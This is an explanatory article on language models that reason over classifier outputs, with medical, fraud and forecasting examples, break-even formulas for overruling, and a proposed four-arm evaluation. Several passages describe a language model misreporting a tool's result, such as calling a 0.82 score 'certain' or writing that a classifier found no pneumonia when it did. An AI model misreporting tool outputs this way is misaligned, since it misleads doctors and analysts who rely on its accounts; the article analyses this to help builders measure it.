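# Language models that reason over classifier outputs: when they improve decisions, and when they overrule or misreport a correct result

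## How a language model is placed on top of a classifier

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories. One classifier might decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and another whether a bank customer is probably laundering money. Classifiers have traditionally passed their output straight to a person or to a fixed rule. Builders of AI systems now often add a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, between the classifier and the person. The language model reads the classifier's output, weighs it against any other information it has, decides on an answer and writes the text that the person sees. Experiments are needed to determine whether this extra step makes decisions more or less accurate than the classifier's own, and the result depends a good deal on how the builder connects the two models.

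This kind of classifier is a specialist model, meaning a model for one narrow task. The language model on top of it is called the reasoning layer. A tool is anything the language model can call for a result, including the classifier, search engines, calculators and programs that run code.

Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks whether the patient has pneumonia. The patient's notes record shortness of breath, swollen ankles, a history of heart failure and no fever. A classifier processes the image and returns "pneumonia, 0.82". A language model receives that result, the doctor's question and the notes, and writes the reply. The notes matter because heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid, which can look much like pneumonia on an X-ray.

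The patient is invented, but the arrangement is close to a real one. *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system of the same name in which a language model answers questions about chest X-rays by calling a classifier and several other specialist models.

### What the classifier computes

MedRAX takes its classifier from the open-source library of chest X-ray models described in *TorchXRayVision* (2021). The classifier is a neural network that shrinks the image to a small square of pixels, passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic with weights learned in training, and outputs one number for each of 18 findings. The library's sample output gives 0.36 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), 0.72 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and 0.90 for infiltration (a looser term for a hazy patch). The network receives only pixels,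 so the swollen ankles don't affect its result.

The 0.82 in the example is a confidence score, the number a classifier attaches to its label. It can be read as an 82% chance of pneumonia only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning its scores match outcomes. Of 100 patients with scores near 0.8, about 80 should turn out to have pneumonia. If only 50 do, the classifier is overconfident, and a score of 0.82 means a chance of only about 50%. Builders can correct for this, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* for a fraud classifier at the Singapore bank OCBC. They fitted a second, very simple model on held-out cases so that a score of 0.8 would come closer to a real frequency of 80%.

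To turn a score into a yes or no, the system needs a decision threshold, and it treats any case that scores at or above that threshold as positive. The example patient counts as having pneumonia with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.9. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Their example is a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, for which doctors often use a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, they accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every necessary one, because leaving a cancer in place is much worse than operating unnecessarily.

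The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that a system flags as positive. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and at a given threshold the classifier flags 80 of them along with 90 of the other 900, the false positive rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. This differs from the share of flagged cases that are false positives, which here is 90 out of 170, or 53%. A classifier with a low false positive rate can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags if the disease is rare enough.

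AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a classifier ranks cases and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two patients with pneumonia score 0.82 and 0.40, and three without it score 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, there are six pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in every pair except 0.40 against 0.55, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

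AUROC depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks patients, so a classifier can rank them very well and still produce outputs that cannot be read as probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every output of the ovarian model by 100 would not change its AUROC, but the scaled outputs would lead to a recommendation against extensive surgery for women at extremely high risk of cancer.

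*TorchXRayVision* describes a rescaling step for chest X-ray scores. For each disease, it finds the threshold *t* at which the true positive rate (the share of sick patients flagged) exceeds the false positive rate by the widest margin, then stretches the scale so that *t* lands on 0.5. A raw score *x* up to *t* becomes *x*/(2*t*), and a higher one becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)/(2(1 − *t*)). If *t* is 0.10, a raw score of 0.10 becomes 0.50, and a raw score of 0.68 becomes 0.82. The library's documentation calls this calibration, but the aim is a convenient cut-off at 0.5, and the formula doesn't make the scores match observed frequencies. Choosing *t* this way also treats catching the sick and clearing the healthy as equally important, which according to Van Calster and colleagues is almost never true in medicine.

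### How the score reaches the language model

A language model works on text (many current ones also accept images), so the classifier's output has to become text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the usual exchange. The application, the ordinary program that runs the whole system, sends the language model the user's question and a written description of each available tool. The language model replies with a structured request, such as a request to run the classifier on a particular image file. The application runs the classifier and sends the conversation back with the result added. The language model then writes its answer or requests another tool. The application normally sends the result as a string of characters in any format the developer chooses, and according to the guide, "the model will interpret that string as needed."

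According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the language model gets the tool's description and the returned result, but never the code behind them. In the running example, it gets "pneumonia, 0.82" and perhaps a few lines about what the tool does. It has no information about the classifier's decision threshold, calibration, false positive rate, or the kind of patients in the training images unless the builder supplies it.

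Real tool descriptions can omit information needed to interpret the scores. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, reproduce the description of MedRAX's classifier. It lists the 18 findings and describes the output as probabilities from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning higher likelihood, but it gives no threshold or error rates. If the scores have been through the rescaling step, calling them "probabilities" is also wrong, and a language model cannot tell this from the description.

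Systems differ in how much of the classifier's output they give the language model. In the radiology system of *EviAgent* (2026), the classifier provides only a list of the diseases it detected, so the language model can't tell a borderline pneumonia from an obvious one. The OCBC system gives its language model the score, the score's percentile among customers, and the ten features that affected the score most, with each feature's value and whether it raised or lowered the score. The OCBC application also runs the steps in a fixed order, so the language model receives the classifier's result without having to request it.

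### What the language model may do with it

The simplest option is for the language model to adopt the classifier's output as the final answer and tell the doctor that the patient has pneumonia. It can also overrule the output and give a different answer, for instance that the absence of fever and the swollen ankles point to heart failure. Between these two options, it can combine the 0.82 with other evidence and reach its own judgement, which may or may not agree with the classifier. A conventional statistical model that merged the score with the notes would have an explicit weight for each, but a language model's weighting is implicit, so a builder cannot simply read it off.

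A language model can postpone its decision by calling another tool. Fallahpour and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks MedRAX to mark the main disease on an X-ray. The classifier returns 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis. The language model picks effusion, calls a second specialist model that draws a box around the affected area, and replies that the X-ray "shows clear signs of pleural effusion". The reply adopts the classifier's top result, but it gives the 95% as "clear signs" and omits the atelectasis. The user had asked only about the main disease, and MedRAX's interface displays the tool outputs alongside the reply, so a careful reader could recover both details, though not from the final sentence alone.

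The builder decides how freely a language model may choose among these courses. As Li and colleagues summarise them, the instructions for MedRAX tell the language model to rely on its own reading of the image, use tools as complementary evidence and assess their outputs critically. In *EviAgent*, the language model organises all its later reasoning around the diseases on the classifier's list. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives the language model more independence. The model starts with only a case number and gathers evidence through four tools, one of which returns a fraud classifier's score and the five features that contributed most to it. It must consult at least two sources, has up to eight rounds to do so, and must finish with a verdict of fraud, not fraud or escalate. Escalating leaves the case for further investigation without adopting or overruling the classifier's result.

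### Why builders add the layer

One reason to place a language model on top of a classifier is that it can use information in a form the classifier cannot. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) point out that most models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use structured data such as vital signs and laboratory values. Much of what helps a doctor confirm sepsis or rule it out is in free-text notes that a language model can read, such as first-examination notes and scan reports.

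Specialist models also tend to work in isolation. A hospital may have one model that names diseases, another that outlines organs and a third that drafts reports, and Fallahpour and colleagues blame this fragmentation for the slow uptake of such models in clinics. A language model can act as a controller that calls each one when needed, and in MedRAX a builder can add a new tool without retraining anything. Xu (2026) argues in *AI Agent Systems* that giving every tool fixed input and output formats lets people later inspect what passes between the tools and the language model. The tools can still disagree under a single controller, and *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists merging their outputs and resolving conflicts among them as major unsolved problems for X-ray systems.

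OCBC wanted a language model mainly to explain the classifier's output. An early version of the bank's system showed analysts the classifier's score beside a chart of feature contributions. The analysts found the charts slow to interpret, and reading them required knowing how the model defined its features. A sentence describing a sudden spike in incoming money was easier to act on than a variable name and a number. A language model can also answer follow-up questions. A doctor can ask which lung is worse affected, for example, whereas a classifier alone provides only its 18 numbers.

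Only some of these reasons concern accuracy. Notes and additional tools could improve the decision because they supply facts about the patient that the classifier lacked. A clearer explanation adds no such facts, so a builder who wants only that can keep the classifier's decision and use the language model just to explain it.

Both kinds of system are in use. Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began running Shashikumar and colleagues' system in May 2024. Its language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that mimic it. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to explain to analysts why the classifier flagged a customer as a possible money mule, someone whose account passes on stolen funds. Microsoft offers an agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools) that reviews security alerts in its Defender product. The agent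 closes the alerts it judges to be false alarms, leaves the rest open for a human analyst, and explains each decision in writing.

### The four outcomes

For a yes-or-no question, the classifier's result is either right or wrong, and the language model either adopts or overrules it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Language model adopts the result | Language model overrules the result |
|---|---|---|
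| **Classifier right** (the patient has pneumonia) | The correct answer stands: the doctor reads "pneumonia". | A break: a right result turns wrong, and the doctor reads "no pneumonia". |
| **Classifier wrong** (the patient has heart failure only) | The error passes through: the doctor reads "pneumonia". | A fix: a wrong result turns right, and the doctor reads "no pneumonia". |

Only the cases in the right-hand column change the classifier's result. The reasoning layer makes the system more accurate than the classifier alone when it corrects more wrong results than it overturns right ones, a condition that can be stated exactly with a short break-even formula. Even an excellent classifier makes some errors. If its scores are well calibrated, about 18 of every 100 patients who score 0.82 do not have pneumonia. An ideal language model would overrule those 18 results and adopt the other 82,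 but it can't use the score to tell them apart because all 100 patients have the same one. When there are more than two possible answers, the language model can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

The table also doesn't show whether the written report matches the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier scores pneumonia at 0.82, but the language model decides against pneumonia. It could report the score and explain that the notes make heart failure more likely, or it could write that the classifier found no sign of pneumonia. Both reports belong in the same cell of the table, but only the first lets the doctor see the disagreement and question it. The language model can also misreport the score when its answer is correct, for example by describing 0.82 as "certain".

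Li and colleagues use two scales to score how a language model has used a tool. One rates whether the reasoning cites the tool's output faithfully, with full marks for quoting specific values or findings and the lowest mark for wrong values or inverted findings. The other rates whether the tool's output is consistent with the final answer. The scales overlap somewhat, because the citation scale also takes marks off a language model that acknowledges a tool's result and openly rejects it. For the doctor in the example, that open rejection would accurately report what the classifier returned.

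## When a second judge can improve on a classifier

The language model acts as a second judge of the classifier's result. The more accurate the classifier is, the fewer errors the language model can fix and the more correct results it can overturn, so a language model that improves a mediocre classifier's results can make a good one's worse.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the share of cases the classifier gets right. Let *f* be the share of its wrong results that the language model fixes, and *b* the share of its right results that the language model breaks. The fixes add (1 − *a*)*f* to accuracy and the breaks subtract *ab*, so

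change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

The change is positive only if *f*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), the number of right results for every wrong one. At 90% accuracy, the language model must be more than 9 times as likely to overrule a wrong result as a right one, and at 99% accuracy, more than 99 times as likely.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right. The language model corrects 30 of the 100 wrong results (30%) and makes 50 of the 900 right ones wrong (5.6%). It is more than five times as likely to overrule a wrong result as a right one, so its disagreement is some evidence of an error. Accuracy still falls from 90% to 88%, because there are nine times as many right results as wrong ones.

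The table gives the break-even ratio for several classifiers and the highest break rate a language model can have if it fixes half of the errors.

| Classifier accuracy | *f*/*b* must exceed | Break-even *b* if *f* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

With the rates from the example, the language model would raise accuracy from the classifier's 80% to nearly 82%. If the builder then switched to a 90% classifier and kept the language model, the language model would lower accuracy. In practice *f* might also fall, since the errors that remain in a better classifier are often the harder ones.

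For a yes-or-no question, every overrule either corrects an error or introduces one, so the second judge improves accuracy only if more than half of its overrules are right. In the example, 30 of 80 are right, or 37.5%. When there are more than two possible answers, some overrules replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged, but the corrections must still outnumber the new errors.

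The condition also applies to any subset of cases. If the scores are calibrated, about 55% of positive calls are correct among patients who score 0.55, so the ratio only has to exceed 1.2 for them. For patients who score 0.82, it has to exceed 4.6. A language model that lowers accuracy overall may therefore raise it among borderline cases.

### When misses and false alarms have different costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. In Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian tumour example, the 10% threshold means that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Suppose the language model again corrects 30 of the classifier's mistakes and overturns 50 of its correct results.

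If all 80 overrules change "benign" to "malignant", the fixes prevent 30 missed cancers and the breaks cause 50 unnecessary operations. The fixes gain 270 units and the breaks lose 50, so the patients are better off by 220 units even though accuracy falls by two percentage points. If all 80 overrules instead change "malignant" to "benign", the fixes gain 30 units and the breaks lose 450, for a net loss of 420 units with the same fall in accuracy.

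If a classifier's threshold *t* reflects the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, changing negative results to positive improves decisions overall when more than a share *t* of those changes are right, and changing positive results to negative does so when more than 1 − *t* are right. At a threshold of 10%, those shares are 10% and 90%. A builder therefore needs to count right and wrong overrules separately for each direction. This matters particularly for a system like Microsoft's alert-reviewing agent, because all its overrules turn a positive into a negative, and a wrong one closes the alert on a real attack.

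### The information condition

Suppose the language model receives "pneumonia, 0.82" and nothing else about the patient, the score is calibrated, and the threshold suits the costs. If the model overrules 10 of every 100 such results, it has no basis for choosing which ones, so on average it will break about 8 correct results and fix about 2 wrong ones. It overrules right and wrong results at the same rate, so *f*/*b* is 1, well below the required 4.6.

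Better reasoning can't change this, because the language model has only the score to reason from. The same argument holds at every other score, so the model's best policy is to adopt the classifier's result every time. It can do better only if it has evidence that the classifier lacked, or if it can correct a fault in the score or the threshold.

The patient's notes are evidence of the first kind, and Bayes' rule shows how strong they must be to change the decision. A score of 0.82 means odds of 82 to 18, or about 4.6 to 1, in favour of pneumonia. The notes point to heart failure instead. Suppose that, among patients with this score, 60% of those without pneumonia have notes like these, compared with 10% of those with it. The notes are then six times as common without pneumonia, which divides the odds by six. The new odds are about 0.76 to 1, a probability of 43%. The language model should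 therefore overrule the classifier if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 10%. To bring the probability below 10%, the notes would have to be more than 41 times as common among patients without pneumonia.

The calculation compares patients with the same score because evidence can overlap. If a hazy patch on an X-ray produced the high score, and the notes mention that a radiologist saw that patch on the same X-ray, a language model that treats the note as separate evidence counts the patch twice. A language model that looks at the X-ray itself sees the same image as the classifier, so it helps only if it notices something the classifier missed. Free-text notes offer more new information, which is the rationale for the sepsis system at UC San Diego.

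A second judge can also improve on a classifier by correcting faults in its score. If the classifier is overconfident, so that a score of 0.82 really means a 50% probability, a language model told this could adjust for it. But a fault that affects every case in the same way doesn't need a language model, since a simple fitted correction like the one at OCBC removes it. A language model is more useful when the fault is specific to one case, for example when the notes show that the X-ray belongs to another patient.

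### Experts who overruled formulas

Psychologists studied a very similar question for decades, with human experts in place of the language model. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining data about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation. A language model is closer to the clinical method, even though it is software, because its weighting of the facts is implicit.

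Paul Meehl set out the case for overruling a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He imagined an equation that gives a probability of 0.90 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor had just broken his leg, nobody who knew this would stick with the equation. The broken leg satisfies the information condition because the equation doesn't include it and it is strong enough evidence to outweigh odds of 9 to 1.

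Experts see too many exceptions to statistical rules. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 review, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, describes a study in which clinicians used intelligence-test results to identify progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Using the same data, inexperienced clinicians classified 63% correctly and experienced ones 58%. When clinicians also received the rule's conclusion, the inexperienced group improved to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, but both would have reached 83% by always adopting the rule's answer.

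The broadest figures come from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of research on human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction by experts. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinical prediction in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experts did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews, so personal information that might have revealed exceptions to the mechanical prediction did not, on the whole, help them.

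An old objection is that a statistic about a group doesn't apply to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport, quoted in Meehl's book, denied that an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes gives any particular one of them an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that an individual may differ from the group in ways that matter, but an expert who departs from the group rate needs to know something relevant about the individual. The studies measured how often experts who believed they had such knowledge were right. Another suggestion is to use both methods, but that doesn't settle a yes-or-no decision when the two disagree.

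The many ties are a better reason for caution, since the choice of method made little difference in a large share of the studies. The results also apply only partly to language models. In many of these comparisons, the formula and the expert had the same recorded facts. An X-ray classifier doesn't use the notes, so a language model that reads them is more likely to find a real broken-leg exception, a fact that justifies overruling the classifier. Language models also have different weaknesses from clinicians, so their fix and break rates have to be measured in experiments with language models.

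### Language models that see a crowd's forecast

Forecasting provides such experiments. The language model receives a probability from a human crowd or a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, instead of a classifier's score. These people have often read the news and may know more than the language model, whereas an X-ray classifier has less information about the patient than the language model does. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how language models combine a number with their own judgement than of how much they could add to a classifier.

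These studies measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models at the time, on 31 yes-or-no questions from a public forecasting tournament. After each model gave a first forecast, the researchers told it the human crowd's median forecast and asked it to revise its own as it saw fit, warning it that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong. They ran this process three times per question with each model.

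Both models improved, with GPT-4's average Brier score falling from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. They also, sensibly, revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the crowd. But a plain average of each model's first forecast and the crowd's median did better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

A plain average is hard to beat because the errors of two forecasts partly cancel. For forecasts *p* and *q*, the squared error of their average equals the mean of their two squared errors minus (*p* − *q*)²/4. If the forecasts are 0.9 and 0.5 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The average forecast's squared error is never higher than the mean of the two squared errors, but it can be higher than the better forecast's, as it is here.

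Schoenegger and colleagues had not registered the comparison with the average in advance, so it was exploratory. Their significance test also treated the three runs on each question as separate observations, which probably overstates the certainty. They did not compare the revised forecasts with the crowd's median alone. The experiment therefore suggests that the models combined the two forecasts less well than averaging would have, but it does not show whether the models improved on the crowd.

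*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a forecasting system on 76 questions from prediction markets. The market price alone scored 0.096, where lower is better. A language model that saw the price but could not search the web scored 0.103, so its changes made the forecast slightly worse. When it could search for news, it scored 0.075, clearly better than the price, as the information condition would predict. The researchers also asked a language model to read several forecasts of the same event and produce a final one. It did substantially worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results by having it look for disagreements among the forecasts and run new searches to settle them.

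New evidence doesn't always help, however. *ForecastBench* (2024), a large comparison of forecasting systems, gave GPT-4o crowd or market values for questions from prediction markets. Its score worsened from 0.085 with those values alone to 0.104 when it also received news articles. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Alur and colleagues found that the quality of the search matters a lot, which may explain part of the difference.

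Alur and colleagues ran their tests on events that had already happened, so a search could turn up the answer. Tao, Li and Fan (*ForecastGym*, 2026) measured this problem by repeating searches after the outcomes were known, with filters meant to exclude later pages. For one search service, the filtered results still practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their own search results leaked the answer in this way, and they ran checks to limit the effect, but their figure of 0.075 still deserves some caution.

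Tao and colleagues avoided the problem by saving search results while the questions were still open. Four language models then forecast 144 questions from this saved evidence, and all four did worse than the market. When one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also saw the market price in a simulation where it could place trades, it moved its forecasts about halfway to the price. This improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's. A fixed 50:50 blend of the price and the four models' average forecast was 0.006 worse than the market, and a blend with 80% of the weight on the price was only 0.001 worse. The comparison is inexact because the blends used four models and the trading simulation used one, but Gemini's own adjustment again did no better than a fixed formula.

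When a model's forecasts were much worse than the market's, the researchers' automated diagnosis attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts missing from the model's evidence as to misreading the evidence. In one case, the models picked up the decisive fact before the market did. The question was whether a new release would score above 90 on Metascore, an average of critics' reviews. Reviews putting it above the threshold appeared the day after release, and the models' forecasts rose sharply while the market stayed below 50%. Those reviews were a real broken leg, but Claude Sonnet 5 found a false one when it mistook undated pages about a 2018 sports result for coverage of an upcoming match.

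### When two judges complement each other

Combining a stronger judge with a weaker one can give better results than using the stronger one alone. On harder questions from heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.126 against the market's 0.111 (lower is better), but a combination of the two beat the market alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for this kind of gain. The judges must make different errors, and each must be more confident when it is more likely to be right.

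A language model can improve on a classifier when the two make different errors. Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the language model, working from the notes alone, gets 800 right. If the language model's 200 errors include all 100 of the classifier's, it cannot correct any of them. If their errors are unrelated, the language model is right in about 80 of the classifier's 100 errors, so the pair could in principle get about 980 cases right. The oracle gap is the accuracy lost by not picking the best available answer in each case. Researchers have measured it for language models that use graph classifiers, which label items in a network.

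In the same example, always siding with the language model would correct 80 errors and introduce 180. To improve on the classifier, the system needs some sign of which judge to trust in each case. A judge's confidence can provide one only if it tends to be higher when the judge is right than when it is wrong.

Yáñez and colleagues tested their conditions on a task in which the judge sees two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with altered results, and has to pick the original. They had 503 judgements from 171 human experts, along with the choices of three versions of Llama 2. The humans rated their own confidence, and the researchers measured each language model's confidence by the difference in how improbable it rated the two texts. The humans were slightly less accurate than the language models, but they made errors on different items, and adding a human judgement improved every combination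 of language models.

A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, combined the judgments, so neither the humans nor the language models had to decide whom to trust. It multiplies each judge's confidence (positive for one answer, negative for the other) by a fixed weight for that judge, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. The fitted weights reflect how accurate and well calibrated each judge is. This use of one model's output as another's input is called stacking.

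The same method can combine a classifier with a language model. A probability *p* converts to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are positive above 50% and negative below it. The classifier's 0.82 becomes 1.52. If the language model reads only the notes and puts the chance of pneumonia at 25%, its log-odds are −1.10. Suppose that earlier cases gave a weight of 1 for the classifier, 0.6 for the language model and no constant term. The weighted sum is 1.52 − 0.66 = 0.86, which converts back to a probability of about 70%.

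When one judge is much more accurate than the other, the weaker one can add little, so Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose language models and test items that kept the humans and machines close in accuracy. A stacked model also needs past cases with known outcomes to fit its weights, and it can't respond to an unexpected fact, such as a broken leg, unless that fact changes one of its inputs. A language model can respond to facts that nobody anticipated, which is the main argument for letting it make the final decision.

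### A fair test of the layered system

These results point to a test with four arms, all run on the same cases:

- the classifier alone, at the threshold that suits the costs;
- the language model alone, with the notes and any other evidence but without the classifier's output;
- a fixed average of the two, or a stacked model with weights fitted on separate cases;
- the layered system, in which the language model sees the classifier's output and decides.

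Many evaluations compare only the second and fourth arms. A large improvement there shows that the classifier helps the language model, as the crowd's median helped GPT-4, but the first arm is needed to check whether the classifier alone does better than both. The third arm shows whether the language model's case-by-case judgement is better than a formula that uses the same two opinions. If the layered system beats the classifier but loses to the stacked model, the notes contain useful evidence and the language model is weighing it badly.

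For each case, the builder should record the classifier's label and score, the final answer, and the true outcome. If the final answer overruled the classifier, the record should also show in which direction, and whether the change corrected an error or introduced one. A layered system that calls more patients positive will catch more disease and raise more false alarms, but lowering the classifier's threshold could do the same. A fair comparison therefore tests the layered system and the classifier at the same false positive rate, or compares the total harm from their errors.

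The log can also be used to check how easily chance could produce the result, because only the fixes and breaks affect the comparison between the first and fourth arms. If a language model's overrules on a yes-or-no question were equally likely to be fixes or breaks, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 50 would occur only about 3% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 12 fixes to 8 breaks would occur about half the time, so it is weak evidence of a gain. A very accurate classifier therefore needs a large test, since at 99% accuracy, 1,000 cases contain only about 10 errors to fix.

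Every arm of the test should use only evidence that existed when the decision was due. A hospital's records may include a discharge summary that names the final diagnosis, and a language model that reads it will seem very good at overruling the classifier. Language models can also give different answers to the same case on different runs. Alur and colleagues found this to be a serious problem in forecasting, and got much better results by combining many runs. If the layered system gets several runs per case, the language model on its own should get the same number. Otherwise, a gain that comes from repetition will look like a gain from the layered arrangement.

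## Showing the language model the classifier's label and score in every case

In the simplest layered design, the application includes the classifier's label and confidence score in the language model's prompt, and the language model gives the final label in every case. Researchers first tested this design thoroughly in 2023, on short texts. Later trials applied it or similar designs to loans, hospital records and security alerts.

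### SuperICL, the 2023 version

*Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SuperICL, short for "super in-context learning". In-context learning means giving a language model a few solved examples in the prompt so that it can pick up the task. Prompts at the time had room for only a few dozen examples, while a training set could hold many thousands. The researchers therefore trained a small model on the whole training set and passed its predictions to a large one.

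They first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, by training it further on one task's labelled examples until it worked as a classifier. They then ran it on 32 randomly chosen training examples. The prompt listed each example's text, RoBERTa's label and confidence score, and the correct label. The test item came last, with RoBERTa's label and score but not the correct label, which GPT-3.5 had to predict. If GPT-3.5 overruled RoBERTa, the researchers could ask it to explain why.

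The solved examples also give the language model some indication of how reliable a score is. In one published prompt, RoBERTa wrongly labels two sentences equivalent with a confidence of 0.51 and correctly labels another pair not equivalent with a confidence of 0.98.

The table gives accuracy in percent on five tasks. GPT-3.5 alone received the same 32 examples without RoBERTa's output.

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | RoBERTa alone | SuperICL |
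|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 80.80 | 88.68 | 89.31 |
| SST-2: is a sentence from a film review positive? | 91.39 | 96.44 | 96.79 |
| QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 80.52 | 94.07 | 94.16 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 81.64 | 92.11 | 92.14 |
| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | 60.05 | 83.09 | 86.03 |

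SuperICL beat GPT-3.5 alone by 5 to 26 points, but it beat the RoBERTa classifier alone by less than one point on every task in the table except MRPC. Most of the improvement over GPT-3.5 therefore came from RoBERTa.

GPT-3.5 rarely overruled the classifier. On SST-2 it did so in 0.23% of cases, only two of the 872 test sentences, and was right both times. On MNLI it overruled 0.22% of results and was right in 82% of those cases. The 0.22% figure is inconsistent with the 0.63-point gain in the accuracy table, because changing 0.22% of the labels can raise accuracy by at most 0.22 points.

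Of the three tasks analysed, only MRPC had enough overrules for the break-even test. GPT-3.5 overruled 51 of RoBERTa's 408 results (12.5%). It corrected 33 of the 69 errors (48%) and wrongly changed 18 of the 339 correct results (5.3%). It was therefore 9 times as likely to overrule a wrong result as a correct one, above the break-even ratio of 4.9 at RoBERTa's accuracy. These counts imply a gain of 15 pairs, but the accuracy table implies 12. If overrules were equally likely to correct a result or make it wrong, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 18 would occur about 5% of the time. The gain also depended on which examples the researchers drew. Over five random draws, accuracy ranged from 84.3% to 88.0%, always above RoBERTa's 83.1%.

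### What the confidence score contributed

On MRPC, GPT-3.5 mostly overruled RoBERTa when RoBERTa's confidence was low. Xu and colleagues show this in a chart of the score distribution, but they don't report what share of the overrules were correct at each confidence level. The results therefore show that GPT-3.5 took the score into account, but not how much more often its overrules were correct when the score was low.

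In two of their examples, GPT-3.5 changed a label that RoBERTa had given with low confidence, once correctly and once wrongly. The first was a film review that began with "no" but went on to say that no recent fantasy film had matched the showmanship of this one. RoBERTa labelled it negative with a confidence of 0.54, apparently because of the opening word, and GPT-3.5 corrected the label to positive. In the other example, the first sentence said that nobody would buy a stock without the discount, and the second said that nobody would buy it with one. RoBERTa correctly labelled this a contradiction with a confidence of 0.6, but GPT-3.5 changed the label to "follows from".

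The researchers also tested the prompt with parts removed. When they kept the solved examples but removed the confidence scores, accuracy on MRPC fell from 86.0% to 83.1%, the same as RoBERTa's own. When they kept the test item's score but removed the examples, it fell to 83.6%. The score therefore helped mainly when the prompt also showed cases where RoBERTa had been right or wrong at various scores, which suggests that giving the model a score such as 0.82 without those examples has little benefit.

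### Where SuperICL's gains shrank or reversed

The researchers replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa V3, a stronger classifier that scored 90.4% on MRPC. The gain from GPT-3.5 shrank from 2.9 points to 0.5, which is two sentence pairs out of 408. The break-even condition predicts this drop, since the required ratio rises from 4.9 to 9.5.

On 3,200 sentence pairs that people had written to fool language models, RoBERTa scored only 31%, slightly worse than random guessing among three answers. GPT-3.5 alone scored 55%, and SuperICL, which combines the two, scored 47%. Adding the classifier made GPT-3.5 less accurate here, which a comparison of SuperICL with RoBERTa alone would not have shown.

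In a test covering 15 languages, the classifier's training examples for the task were all in English, so the language model, GPT-3.5, could add knowledge of its own. Average accuracy rose from 73.0% with the classifier alone to 74.1% with GPT-3.5 added. Accuracy improved in 14 of the languages, with the largest gain, 5 points, in German. In Urdu, where GPT-3.5 alone was only 51% accurate, adding it lowered accuracy from the classifier's 63.6% to 57.9%.

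### Later work on text

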